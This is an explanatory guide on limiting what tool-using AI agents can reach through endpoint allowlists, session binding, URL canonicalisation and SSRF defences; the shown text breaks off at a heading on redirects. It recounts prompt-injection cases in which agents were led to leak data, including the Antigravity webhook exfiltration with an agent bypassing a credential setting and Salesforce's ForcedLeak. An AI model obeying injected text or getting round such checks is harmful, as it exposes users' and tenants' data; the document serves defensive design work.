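# Endpoint Allowlists and Session Binding: Limiting What Tool-Using AI Agents Can Reach

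## What a tool-using agent can reach, and the two checks

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a web fetcher, a shell or a database query. A model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can look up a customer's records, open web pages and send messages. It can also send data to the wrong place or read data that belongs to somebody else. Two fairly old, simple security controls limit this. An endpoint allowlist is a list of approved network destinations, and requests to any other destination are blocked. Session binding ties each run of the agent to a verified user and that user's organisation, so the agent receives only the data that run may use. Both controls are deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same settings always gets the same verdict, and neither uses a language model to decide.

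For example, a software company might run a support agent for its customers, including two firms, A and B. The agent has three tools: a web fetcher that opens the product documentation and pages that customers link to, a database of support tickets, and a file store with the logs and screenshots that customers upload. One database holds both firms' tickets, which makes A and B *tenants* of the service. The *principal* is the logged-in user the agent acts for.

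### One tool call

Suppose that a user at A asks whether the latest release fixes an export error she reported last week. The application puts her question into the model's context, the sequence of text that the model reads, together with the company's own instructions and a description of each tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, sets out what follows. The model runs nothing itself. It emits a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. The application's code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. In the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a standard interface between models and tools, the core of such a request might look like this:

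```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_tickets",
    "arguments": { "text": "export error" }
  }
}
```

The application turns the request into a database query and runs it under its own account. That account can read every customer's tickets because the agent serves every customer, and the query doesn't identify the user as someone who works at A. The application then adds the matching rows to the context as text.

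When the model calls the web fetcher, it passes an address as the argument. The fetcher's code extracts the scheme, host and port, looks up the host, opens a connection and sends the request. Traffic that leaves the agent's environment this way is called *egress*. A fetch can send data as well as retrieve it, because the receiving server gets anything the model has written into the address or the body. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes leaks in which data leaves in the parameters of a web request while the answer on the user's screen looks ordinary.

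Some tool calls don't pass through the company's code. If a developer turns on web search, web fetching or code execution, Anthropic runs it on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the application receives anything. Where a check can be placed therefore depends partly on who runs the tool.

### Where the arguments come from

The model, not the user at A, produced the search term and the address, and its output depends on everything in its context. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the decisive difference from ordinary software. A conventional program's source code determines which record it names, so an attacker has to change the code or steal a credential to alter that choice. When an agent reads incoming email or a supplier's PDF, an outsider who writes either one can influence the arguments in its tool calls.

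*Prompt injection* means placing text where a model will read it in order to steer what the model does. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposal for authorising tool calls, gives a more exact definition for agents: injection occurs when the model treats text supplied as task data as a reason to change its later tool calls or their arguments. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs in his 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the system and only writes something that it will later process.

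To explain why prompt injection remains unsolved, the post compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and programmers can enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no such separation to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

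Such text can also come from an established company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's ordinary queries, made through the cloud provider's official command-line tool, returned 7,153 bytes of English addressed to the agent. The data it told the agent to send back included the computer's login name, its IP address and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The response carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so it came from a destination that any customer would have approved. An allowlist does not filter what approved hosts send in, but it would block a request carrying the login name out unless that request's destination was also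 on the list.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model in these failures usually carries an outsider's influence to a component that trusts what the model wrote, such as a database or an HTTP client. The model usually does not create the underlying weakness, which is a reason to put the check at the component.

### Two bad outcomes, two predicates

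Two things can go badly wrong for the support company. In the first case, a user at A asks the agent to look at a page she has linked in a ticket. The page contains text aimed at agents, and the model's next fetch call sends pieces of A's tickets to an unfamiliar host, exposing A's data to a stranger.

Or a user at B asks about a known fault, the model's search matches tickets from both firms, and the answer includes A's tickets. This is a *cross-tenant leak*. It can happen without an attacker if the search isn't restricted to B, although an attacker could also use injected text to cause the same search.

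The allowlist check is a condition on each outgoing request $r$:

$$r \text{ leaves only if } \ \mathrm{canonical}(\mathrm{destination}(r)) \in D$$

Here $D$ is the set of approved destinations. Each entry gives a scheme, a host and a port, and sometimes a path. The function $\mathrm{canonical}$ converts a destination to one standard spelling, so that host names that differ only in capitalization compare as equal. The check then blocks the request unless the converted destination exactly matches an entry in $D$.

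The session check is a condition on each record $x$ that a tool would return in session $s$:

$$x \text{ is returned only if } \ \mathrm{valid}(s) \ \wedge\ \mathrm{owner}(x) \in \mathrm{scope}(s)$$

A session is one run of interaction, and the server uses a session identifier to look up its state. A session is valid if the server issued its identifier, the session has not expired, and the caller is the principal it belongs to. A record's owner is a tenant, either A or B. A session's scope is the set of tenants whose data it may use.

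Scope can be narrower than *entitlement*, which covers everything the principal may ever access. An engineer at the software company may be entitled to both firms' tickets, but a session she opens to work on A's problem should have the scope $\{A\}$. Baig and colleagues explain that if the model picks the tenant and the system checks only the entitlement, a single successful injection reaches every tenant the caller is entitled to, including those unrelated to the task.

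The destination check blocks the leak to the stranger, whose host is not in $D$. The session check would not have caught this leak, because in A's own session the owner of the tickets is A and the scope is $\{A\}$. The agent was right to read the tickets, and its only error was sending them to the stranger. The session check stops the leak to B by withholding A's tickets, since A is not in $\{B\}$. The destination check would miss this leak, because the answer travels over the company's ordinary connection to its customer and no request goes to an unapproved host.

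The two checks partly overlap in effect. If B's tickets never enter A's session, a request from that session cannot contain them, even if it gets past the destination check.

### The confused deputy

The general fault had a name long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran a compiler in a directory called SYSX could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

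Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. Having the compiler reject files in SYSX would not have worked, because some users might legitimately write there, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that each identify a file and authorise access to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

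A *confused deputy* is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for their own purpose. The support agent is in the compiler's position. It works for a user at A, but its queries run under the company's broad account, and a web page or a ticket can supply the name of what to fetch. The session check provides some of what the compiler lacked, because the server checks each read against the scope of the session attached to it instead of allowing everything the account can do. The destination check is a weaker remedy by Hardy's standard, because it only compares the host with a list of approved names and lets a request through regardless of whose purpose it serves.

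The compiler behaved the same way every time, but an agent may not. Baig and colleagues call an agent a *stochastic deputy*, which they define by three conditions: it holds more authority than its current request needs, it may choose differently on identical inputs, and it receives instructions and data through one channel. Lan and colleagues add that in the classic cases it was unclear which principal the deputy was serving, whereas an agent that fetches a page for its user may be mistaken about what that one user wanted. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage.

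### Two principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and both checks draw on two of them.

*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. For the support agent, this means checking every fetch and every record. If an administrator at A removes a user at noon, a check from that morning must not let her session read tickets in the afternoon.

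*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers commonly use to connect models to tools. Each controls which tools the model may call, but by default none checks the argument values of each call against a policy that blocks the call in case of doubt. Checking data types is not enough, because a type check accepts any well-formed account number, no matter who owns the account.

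*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) restates complete mediation for agents as the assumption that the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which decides on one request at a time. The assumption fails if the agent also runs a browser that bypasses the monitor. If the support company added such a browser beside its web fetcher, $D$ would govern only part of the traffic.

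The other principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to E. Glaser in 1965, and they argue that it helps people notice mistakes sooner. If the company forgets to put its documentation site in $D$, the agent cannot open the manual, users complain, and someone adds the entry the same day. If the company instead kept a list of forbidden hosts and forgot one, requests to that host would go through, and nobody would have a reason to notice during normal use.

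The same reasoning applies inside the check. An early prototype of ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built for tool calls, let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because a simple comparison with the payment ceiling did not catch it. The corrected version accepts only a finite number within the permitted range and refuses everything else, including any call on which the check runs into an error. Refusing a call when the check cannot finish is known as *failing closed*. The drawback is that the support agent cannot read any tickets while the server that stores sessions is down.

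### Why an instruction to the model is not a check

The company could instead instruct the agent to fetch only from the documentation site and to show customers only their own tickets. That would probably help, but the instructions would sit in the same context as whatever the web page contains, and the agent might not obey them. In Mellafe Zuvic's sandboxed trials of 27 models under injection, the cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call about 60% of the time on average, and the flagship models about 19%. Better models lower the rate, but as Baig and colleagues point out, passing any number of tests can only put a bound on how often a failure happens, not show that it is impossible.

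A retrieved document may contain a notice presented as coming from the company's security team. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) argues that the model cannot verify such a claim of authority from the text of the document alone.

A predicate outside the model works differently because injected text can change only one side of the comparison it makes. The text can change the destination in the model's request but not $D$, and it can change which record the model looks for but not the scope that the server holds for the session. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply an older test for a *reference monitor*, the component of a system that allows or denies every access. The test requires that nothing can bypass the monitor, that nothing can tamper with it, and that people can verify that it works. They find that rules written in a prompt meet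 none of these conditions.

The guarantee covers only what the predicate states. In the sandbox trials reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an external monitor prevented every deletion outside the permitted scope, but misled agents still deleted files inside it. Similarly, a support agent whose session covers A's tickets can still misuse them.

The guarantee also depends on where $D$ and the scope come from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from model output at any stage, including offline preparation. This rules out an agent that adds hosts to its own list when a fetch fails, as well as a list that a model drafted in advance. People have to decide what belongs in $D$, using information that the agent cannot write to.

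## Deciding which destinations to approve

The support company can fill $D$ more reliably from a recording than from memory, because nobody remembers every host that a program contacts. A fetcher that displays pages in a browser also loads fonts and analytics scripts from elsewhere, and many software libraries send error reports to a monitoring service. To make the recording, the company runs the agent on typical tasks and logs every destination. It then removes those the tasks do not need and writes an entry for each one left. Each entry gets an expiry date and an owner who reviews it before then.

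### Recording what the task contacts

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox (an isolated environment in which an agent runs), can produce such a recording. NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal policy and extending it from the log of denied connections, which lists the blocked hosts the task tried to reach. To see what the task does at a host already on the allowlist, the company can use the audit mode described in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. In this mode OpenShell logs requests that break the rules for that host but still lets them through, so the company should make the recording with invented tickets.

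The command that made a request can matter as much as the address. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request where developers review the agent's code. The warning gives the address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer can tell a package installation from an unexpected upload.

A log of denied requests partly records what the model wrote, and injected text may have caused some of that output. Approving hosts because they appear in the log often would break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may derive from model output. A reviewer can use the log to find hosts to consider, but the reason for approving one has to come from the task, not from how often the agent requests it.

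### A list for the support agent

Suppose the company replays a few hundred old questions with invented customers. The log lists the company's documentation site and status page, the ticket service and the cloud storage that holds customers' uploads. It also lists a font server, an error-reporting service, the company's public forum and dozens of sites that customers linked to in their tickets.

The company can leave the font server off the allowlist because the model reads only the text. The error reports can contain parts of the failed request, and therefore parts of a ticket, so the company sends them to its own log instead. It also leaves the forum off the allowlist, because anyone can post there and the manual covers the same questions.

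The customers' links are harder to give up, since the agent was supposed to open them. But nobody can list their hosts in advance, and if the company approved every host that a ticket links to, anyone able to write a ticket could add to $D$. The company therefore requires customers to upload a linked page as a file, which the agent reads from the company's storage. This is somewhat less convenient for customers. The file may still contain an injection, but any fetch the injection triggers cannot reach the stranger's host.

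Four entries remain, all using HTTPS on port 443:

| Program | Host | Method and path | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | `docs.vendor.example` | GET, any path | Documentation team | 30 June 2027 |
| Web fetcher | `status.vendor.example` | GET, `/current` | Operations team | 30 June 2027 |
| Ticket search | `tickets.vendor.example` | POST, `/v1/search` | Support engineering | 30 June 2027 |
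| File reader | `vendor-uploads.cloud.example` | GET, any path | Storage team | 31 March 2027 |

The storage entry expires sooner because its name belongs to a cloud provider. If the company deleted that storage area and forgot to remove the entry, another customer of the provider might be able to register the same name.

This list serves one task. The company's programmers may also run a coding agent, which has to download software packages from public registries. If the whole company shared one list, the support agent could reach those registries too, although it never installs anything. Products differ in how far they encourage shared lists. In GitHub's settings, entries added by an organisation's owners apply to every repository, and a repository's administrators cannot delete them, so an entry meant for one project widens the list for all. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*,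 the documentation for running its coding agent Claude Code on Anthropic's servers, says that each environment has its own list and that administrators cannot set one for the whole organisation. That suits lists written for each task, but to remove a bad host everywhere, a company has to find every environment that includes it.

### How much one entry admits

Broader entries would have been quicker to write. Traditional firewalls filter by ranges of IP addresses, which works well inside a company's own network because the company controls every address. On the public internet, a cloud provider may serve thousands of unrelated customers from the same addresses, so a range that covers the documentation site would probably cover other customers' sites too.

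An entry for a domain is narrower, but often includes its subdomains. In GitHub's firewall, approving `packages.contoso.corp` also approves `prod.packages.contoso.corp`, though other products use different matching rules. If the support company approved `vendor.example` under GitHub's rule, the agent could reach the forum the company has just rejected, as well as any host a colleague sets up next year.

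An entry for an exact host and port excludes neighbouring hosts but still allows everything on the approved one. The documentation site might have a feedback form, which the agent has no reason to fill in. Limiting the request method helps prevent such submissions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the cloud version of its coding agent Codex, describes a setting that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally read data without changing it. An entry can be narrowed further by path, as on GitHub, which accepts a full URL and then allows only that scheme and host, and only pages at or below that path.

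Even a GET request can send data out in its URL. Method and path are also of little use for telling apart requests to services that use GraphQL, a query language in which requests to read and delete a record commonly go to the same path. OpenShell therefore parses GraphQL requests. In an example from NVIDIA, it refuses the operation `deleteRepository` on a host where it allows other changes. Rules this detailed require a more complex setup, because the proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic before it can read a path or an operation.

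OpenShell can also tie a host to particular programs. As NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026) explains, a connection goes through only if the destination and the program both appear in the same block of the policy. A shortened version of NVIDIA's own example looks like this:

```yaml
npm_registry:
  endpoints:
    - host: registry.npmjs.org
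      port: 443
      protocol: rest
      access: read-only
  binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/npm
    - path: /usr/bin/node
```

This entry lets the package manager npm read from the JavaScript package registry but doesn't let a general download tool such as `curl` connect to it at all. However, the entry also covers Node, which runs any JavaScript file it receives, so a script that the agent has just written gets the same access to the registry as npm. Pairing a destination with a program works best when the program does only one job. In the support company, pairing stops the web fetcher from connecting to the ticket service if the model supplies that address, even though the ticket service is on the list for another tool.

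### Hosts that take data from anyone

An allowlist entry, however narrow, protects data only if a trusted party controls what arrives at the host. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, describes popular entries that don't meet this condition, starting with package registries and code hosts. Anyone with a free account can publish on npm or GitHub, so injected text could cause an agent to upload private data where an outsider can read it. Files on GitHub can also carry further instructions to the agent. Google's document host, `docs.google.com`, also serves Google Forms, and a form's address can include the answers, so a plain GET request may be enough to send data to the form's owner.

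Allowlist entries for shared clouds can be too broad. Developers who need one storage area at Amazon or Microsoft sometimes approve `*.amazonaws.com` or `*.blob.core.windows.net`, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain. Any customer of those clouds, including an attacker, can register a name that fits. PromptArmor's remedy is to approve only the exact host, as the support company did for its uploads. This does not work for GitHub or Google Docs, where the company's files and the attacker's share a host name and differ only by path or account. An outsider with an account on an approved service can therefore get data past the list.

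PromptArmor advises similar caution with content delivery networks, which store copies of many customers' files on servers around the world. If a network hosts files uploaded by the public, approving it lets the agent fetch an attacker's files as though they came from a trusted source. It may also let malicious code inside the sandbox contact the attacker.

Webhook services are an even clearer case because they exist to receive data from strangers. A webhook is an address to which one program sends automatic notifications, and developers use these services to inspect test messages. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported that Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, came with a list of approved sites that included `webhook.site`. Anyone can create an address there and read every request sent to it. In PromptArmor's demonstration, hidden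 text in an online programming guide caused the agent to open such an address with the user's credentials and pieces of code attached. The agent also bypassed a setting meant to stop it from reading the credentials.

The check worked, since Antigravity's browser opened only a site on its allowlist, but nobody had asked whether an outsider could read data sent there. Removing that site from the list would have blocked this request, though PromptArmor also found three other leaks that did not need the browser. PromptArmor skipped the usual private disclosure before publishing because Google already warned Antigravity users that data could leak. With only such a warning, users have to find the bad entry in a list they didn't write.

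PromptArmor suggests that, before approving a domain, reviewers find out who controls it and whether the service gives each user an address where that user can monitor requests. Reviewers should also ask whether an attacker could have the agent submit data with the attacker's own API key, or to a form or folder the attacker owns. The support company's documentation site passes if it only serves pages. If the documentation team later opens a public comment section, the site no longer clearly passes, because an agent that can post a comment can publish a ticket.

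### What coding agents may reach by default

Many companies will start from a vendor's list instead of an empty one. The vendors' documentation, as it stood between May and August 2026, gives three quite different starting points for coding agents that run in the cloud:

| Product | Default while the agent works | Some contents of the preset list | Traffic the list does not govern |
|---|---|---|---|
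| OpenAI Codex | No internet access | If the user selects it: `github.com`, `google.com`, `azure.com`, `npmjs.org` | Setup scripts |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's "Trusted" list | Package registries, `gist.github.com`, `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` | GitHub operations and connectors to outside tools |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's recommended list | Registries for operating systems, containers and programming languages | Setup steps and MCP servers |

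Codex has the strictest default. Setup scripts have full internet access so they can install what the project needs, but access is off once the agent takes over. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a cloud environment's stored secrets are available only during setup. A user who turns on access for the agent can start with an empty list, select a preset called "Common dependencies" or allow everything. PromptArmor objects that this preset includes several hosts through which data can leak, and that attacks researchers had already demonstrated on those hosts still worked.

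The version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer also starts with the network off. One setting turns network access on and a second applies the allowlist, so a user who changes only the first gets unrestricted access. With both on, Codex refuses every external destination that the user hasn't added to the list. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This lets work continue without an open network, but someone has to judge each unfamiliar domain while the agent waits.

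Anthropic's default list is much wider and includes `*.amazonaws.com`, a pattern PromptArmor advises against. According to Anthropic, GitHub operations pass through a separate proxy, which restricts API requests to the repositories attached to the session and lets the agent push code only to its current branch. This addresses much of PromptArmor's concern about code hosts. Anthropic describes no similar restriction that would limit Amazon cloud requests to the customer's own storage. Users can replace the default list with their own or turn network access off, but GitHub operations continue under either setting.

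GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent, also starts with an allowlist already in force. The main gap is that the firewall enforcing the list covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company that adds an MCP server for its ticket system has to restrict that server's traffic separately. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

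All three presets exist mainly so that programmers can install packages without looking up each host. That convenience may justify the added risk for an agent that works only on public code. The support agent installs nothing and reads customers' private tickets, so the company should start with an empty list instead of a preset.

### Why entries need an owner and an expiry date

An allowlist entry that was safe when it was approved can become dangerous later, even if nobody edits the list. This happened at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records and lets them build agents with its Agentforce product. *ForcedLeak* (Noma Security, 2025) describes a flaw that Noma reported to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and made public on 25 September. Salesforce's pages could load images only from approved domains. The registration of one of these domains, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had lapsed, and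 Noma bought it for $5 while it was still on the list.

The rest of the flaw was ordinary indirect injection. Outsiders could submit text through a public sales enquiry form, and the agent would read it when an employee later asked it to deal with the enquiry. Noma showed that this text could make the agent put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image on the lapsed domain, so that loading the image sent the data there. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

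Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing its list of trusted URLs on its agents' output. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), it called the list a "crucial defense-in-depth control" against data leaving after a successful injection. The lapsed domain may not have been the only weak entry, since the image policy that Noma published also included `*.amazonaws.com`. PromptArmor recommends that companies using Agentforce add trusted URLs one at a time and disallow images from a site unless the agent's answers need them.

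An owner and an expiry date would have given someone at Salesforce a reason to review the entry again. The expiry date has to fit the risk, though. If the support company reviews its list every six months and a domain lapses the week after a review, a stranger could hold it for most of that time. An automatic daily registration check would shorten the gap for domains the company does not own, and an entry should never outlast its domain's registration. The company should put its own domains on automatic renewal, since the example list depends almost entirely on `vendor.example`.

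At each review, the owner first checks the log and can remove any entry that no task has used since the last review. For each remaining entry, the owner confirms that the same party still controls the host and that outsiders still cannot receive data there, then checks whether the entry could be narrower. If the log contains requests only for the manual's troubleshooting chapter, for example, the documentation entry could be limited to those pages.

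If the owner of an allowlist entry leaves the company and nobody takes it over, the entry should lapse on its expiry date instead of renewing automatically. If the entry was for the status page, somebody will soon notice and ask for it back. NVIDIA's OpenShell lets administrators change network rules while a sandbox is running, so the new owner can restore access to the page without restarting the agent.

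## Checking a request for exact membership

Once the support company has its four entries, it needs code that compares every request with them. This takes more than comparing two strings, because one destination can have many spellings, a host name can lead to different machines at different times, and a server can reply by pointing to another server. Web developers ran into these problems long before agents, in a flaw called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF). MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* defines it as a vulnerability that lets an attacker make a server send requests to arbitrary destinations, and adds that the server typically has broader access than an outsider. The flaw is common. GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 6,658 cases. An agent's web fetcher is unusually exposed to it because the fetcher is built to request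 addresses that a model wrote.

### The steps in order

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives developers the main rules in OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021). They should enforce the scheme, port and destination with a list of what is allowed, turn off HTTP redirects, and watch for host names whose address changes between the check and the connection. OWASP also warns against relying on lists of forbidden destinations or on regular expressions, which are patterns that match many strings at once. For the support agent's fetcher, the rules come to something like this:

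```text
fetch(text, hops):
    url = parse(text)
    if parsing failed, or url has a user name or password: refuse
    dest = (url.scheme, url.host, url.port or the scheme's default)
    if dest is not in D: refuse
    if the request breaks the entry's method or path limit: refuse
    addr = one address from resolve(url.host)
    if addr is not in permitted_addresses(dest): refuse
    reply = send(url, connect_to = addr, follow_redirects = no)
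    if reply is a redirect:
        if hops = 0: refuse
        return fetch(join(url, reply.location), hops - 1)
    return reply
```

The check also refuses the request if any line raises an error, so it fails closed. The code looks up a name only after finding it in $D$, because the lookup sends the name to outside servers, and an injected instruction could have put part of a ticket into that name. The last few lines turn off the HTTP client's automatic redirects, as OWASP advises, and run the whole check on each new address instead.

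### One spelling for each destination

Browsers split a URL into parts by following WHATWG's *URL*, a continually updated standard. The canonical form in the code above keeps only the scheme, host and port. Web developers call this combination an *origin*, and WHATWG recommends it for security decisions.

The parser converts the host to lower case and decodes percent-encoded characters, so `example%2Ecom` becomes `example.com`. It also drops the port if it is the default for the scheme. An HTTPS address with `:443` therefore matches the same address without it, but port 8443 is still a different destination, and often a different program on the same machine.

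The company has to decide whether a hostname with a trailing dot matches the same name without it. In the domain name system, `docs.vendor.example.` usually leads to the same machine as `docs.vendor.example`, but under the WHATWG URL Standard they are distinct hosts. The company can leave them distinct if it uses an allowlist, since the worst result is that the agent occasionally fails to open a page of the manual. If it used a list of forbidden hosts instead, a request could reach a forbidden machine by adding a dot to the hostname.

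Text before an `@` sign in a URL is a user name, and the host comes after it. Someone skimming `https://docs.vendor.example@other.example/` may mistake it for the documentation site, though it leads to `other.example`. None of the company's entries needs a user name, so the fetcher refuses every URL that has one.

Look-alike characters cause more trouble for people than for the comparison. WHATWG's examples include `m` and `rn`, zero and capital O, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters that both look like "a". The parser converts names with non-ASCII characters to an ASCII form that begins with `xn--`, so they don't match any ordinary Latin name. The danger comes earlier, when a reviewer approves a request to add a host without noticing the odd letter. Showing reviewers the converted form exposes the Cyrillic letter but not `rn`, so the company should copy each name from the owner's records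 rather than from the log.

Numeric addresses can also be written in several ways. The parser accepts hexadecimal and octal digits and fewer than four parts, so `0xffffffff` becomes `255.255.255.255`. Circled digits can also turn into an ordinary address, which is one reason OWASP's *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024) warns developers about character transformations when they validate input. A list of forbidden internal addresses has to cover every form. The company's allowlist contains no numeric hosts, so it excludes all numeric addresses, however they are written.

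The company has to run its own entries through the same function when it loads the list. If someone types `Docs.Vendor.Example` and the code stores it unchanged, no request will match it, and the agent can't reach the manual until someone corrects the entry.

Paths are less reliable than origins. A simple text comparison would wrongly place `/foobar` under `/foo`, so WHATWG compares whole segments between slashes. It also resolves `..`, which means "one level up", before comparing paths. Even so, the standard describes path-based authority as inconsistent with the rest of the web and advises against it outside older features such as cookies. The company can still use a path limit to keep the fetcher away from a feedback form, but it should not rely on one to separate its own files from a stranger's on a shared host.

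### Four ways to match

Programmers often use looser rules than equality, usually to save themselves from listing every host. The table compares four rules that a programmer might write to admit the documentation site:

- Substring matching allows a request if its text, exactly as written, contains `vendor.example`.
- Suffix matching allows it if the parsed host ends in `vendor.example`.
- Wildcard matching allows it if the parsed host fits `*.vendor.example`.
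- Exact matching allows it if the canonical form equals HTTPS, `docs.vendor.example` and port 443.

| Request | What is different | Substring | Suffix | Wildcard | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.vendor.example/export` | Nothing | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `https://DOCS.Vendor.Example/export` | Letter case | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `https://docs.vendor.example:8443/` | Port | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
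| `http://docs.vendor.example/` | No encryption | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| `https://docs.vendor.example./export` | Trailing dot | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `https://forum.vendor.example/` | Neighbouring host | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| `https://notvendor.example/` | Another owner's domain | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| `https://vendor.example.other.example/` | Approved name at the front | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
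| `https://docs.vendor.example@other.example/` | Approved name as user name | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `https://docs.vendоr.example/` | Cyrillic "о" in "vendor" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `http://127.0.0.1/?ref=vendor.example` | Internal address | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Substring matching allows nine of the eleven requests, and one of the two it refuses is a legitimate request for the manual. Substring matching fails because anyone can put the approved text in a URL that leads elsewhere. Suffix matching checks the right part of the URL but ignores the boundary between labels, so anyone can pass the check by registering `notvendor.example`.

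The wildcard enforces that boundary and admits none of the outside hosts in the table. Its errors all involve the company's own machines: a different port, an unencrypted connection and the public forum. That may be acceptable for `vendor.example`, where only the company can create names, but not for a shared cloud domain.

Exact matching allows only the two requests for the manual. It requires an entry for every host and causes an outage each time a service moves to a new name. A list of four entries takes little work to maintain, but a coding agent that downloads from dozens of registries and their mirrors would need far more maintenance, which helps explain why vendors' presets use wildcards.

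### When two parsers disagree

Even with a correct list and a correct comparison, a checker can approve the wrong request if it reads the URL differently from the HTTP client. This happens easily because the two often come from different libraries, which follow different rules. Browsers use WHATWG's standard, while many other programs follow the older RFC 3986. *URL Specification*, a formal restatement of WHATWG's rules, is partly intended to describe concisely how the two standards differ.

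For example, WHATWG's parser treats a backslash in an HTTPS address as a forward slash, so the host name ends there. A parser with older rules may read on to an `@` sign and treat everything before it as a user name. Given a URL with both characters, the checker could extract the documentation site's host name while the client connects to an unlisted host. Reviewing $D$ would not reveal the problem, because $D$ is correct and only the parsers disagree.

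The remedy is to parse the model's text once and have the fetcher pass only the parsed parts to the client. If a client accepts only a string, the fetcher should build a new one from those parts.

The fetcher can also be stricter than a browser. WHATWG's parser reports a *validation error* for a misplaced backslash or a user name in a URL, but it usually continues parsing, partly because browsers must handle badly written pages. A fetcher that stops at any validation error avoids many of the inputs on which parsers disagree. The agent will fail to open some links that contain these errors, but the company can fix the ones on its own documentation site.

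### From a name to an address

Whoever runs the domain name system (DNS) records for a host name decides where on the network a request to that name will go, because the fetcher gets the numeric address from those records. That address may be inside the company. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) describes a public name that resolves to `127.0.0.1`, the address at which a computer reaches itself. OWASP notes that many servers run local services there without requiring a password. Cloud machines also have an internal address that returns information about the machine, which OWASP lists among the usual targets.

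The fetcher therefore checks the address as well as the name. For the documentation site, the status page and the uploads, the company can permit any public address and refuse internal ones. That rule would break the ticket search if the ticket service is on the internal network, as such services often are. In that case, the service's allowlist entry should specify its expected internal address, and the fetcher should accept only that one.

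Checking the address helps only if the connection goes to that same address. Many HTTP clients accept a host name and look it up themselves, so a program that checks the address and then calls such a client makes two lookups. The owner of the name can return a harmless address for the first lookup and an internal address for the second, an attack called *DNS rebinding*. The code above resolves the name once and connects to the address it checked, while still using the host name to verify the server's certificate.

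That certificate itself gives some protection. An internal server will rarely hold a valid certificate for `docs.vendor.example`, so if DNS redirected an HTTPS request there, the request would fail before the fetcher sent any of its contents. Plain HTTP has no such protection. With an exact list, an attacker would also need to control the DNS records for one of the four listed names, for example after a domain had lapsed. The address check matters much more for an agent that may open pages on strangers' domains, because the owners can change their DNS records at any time.

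### Redirects

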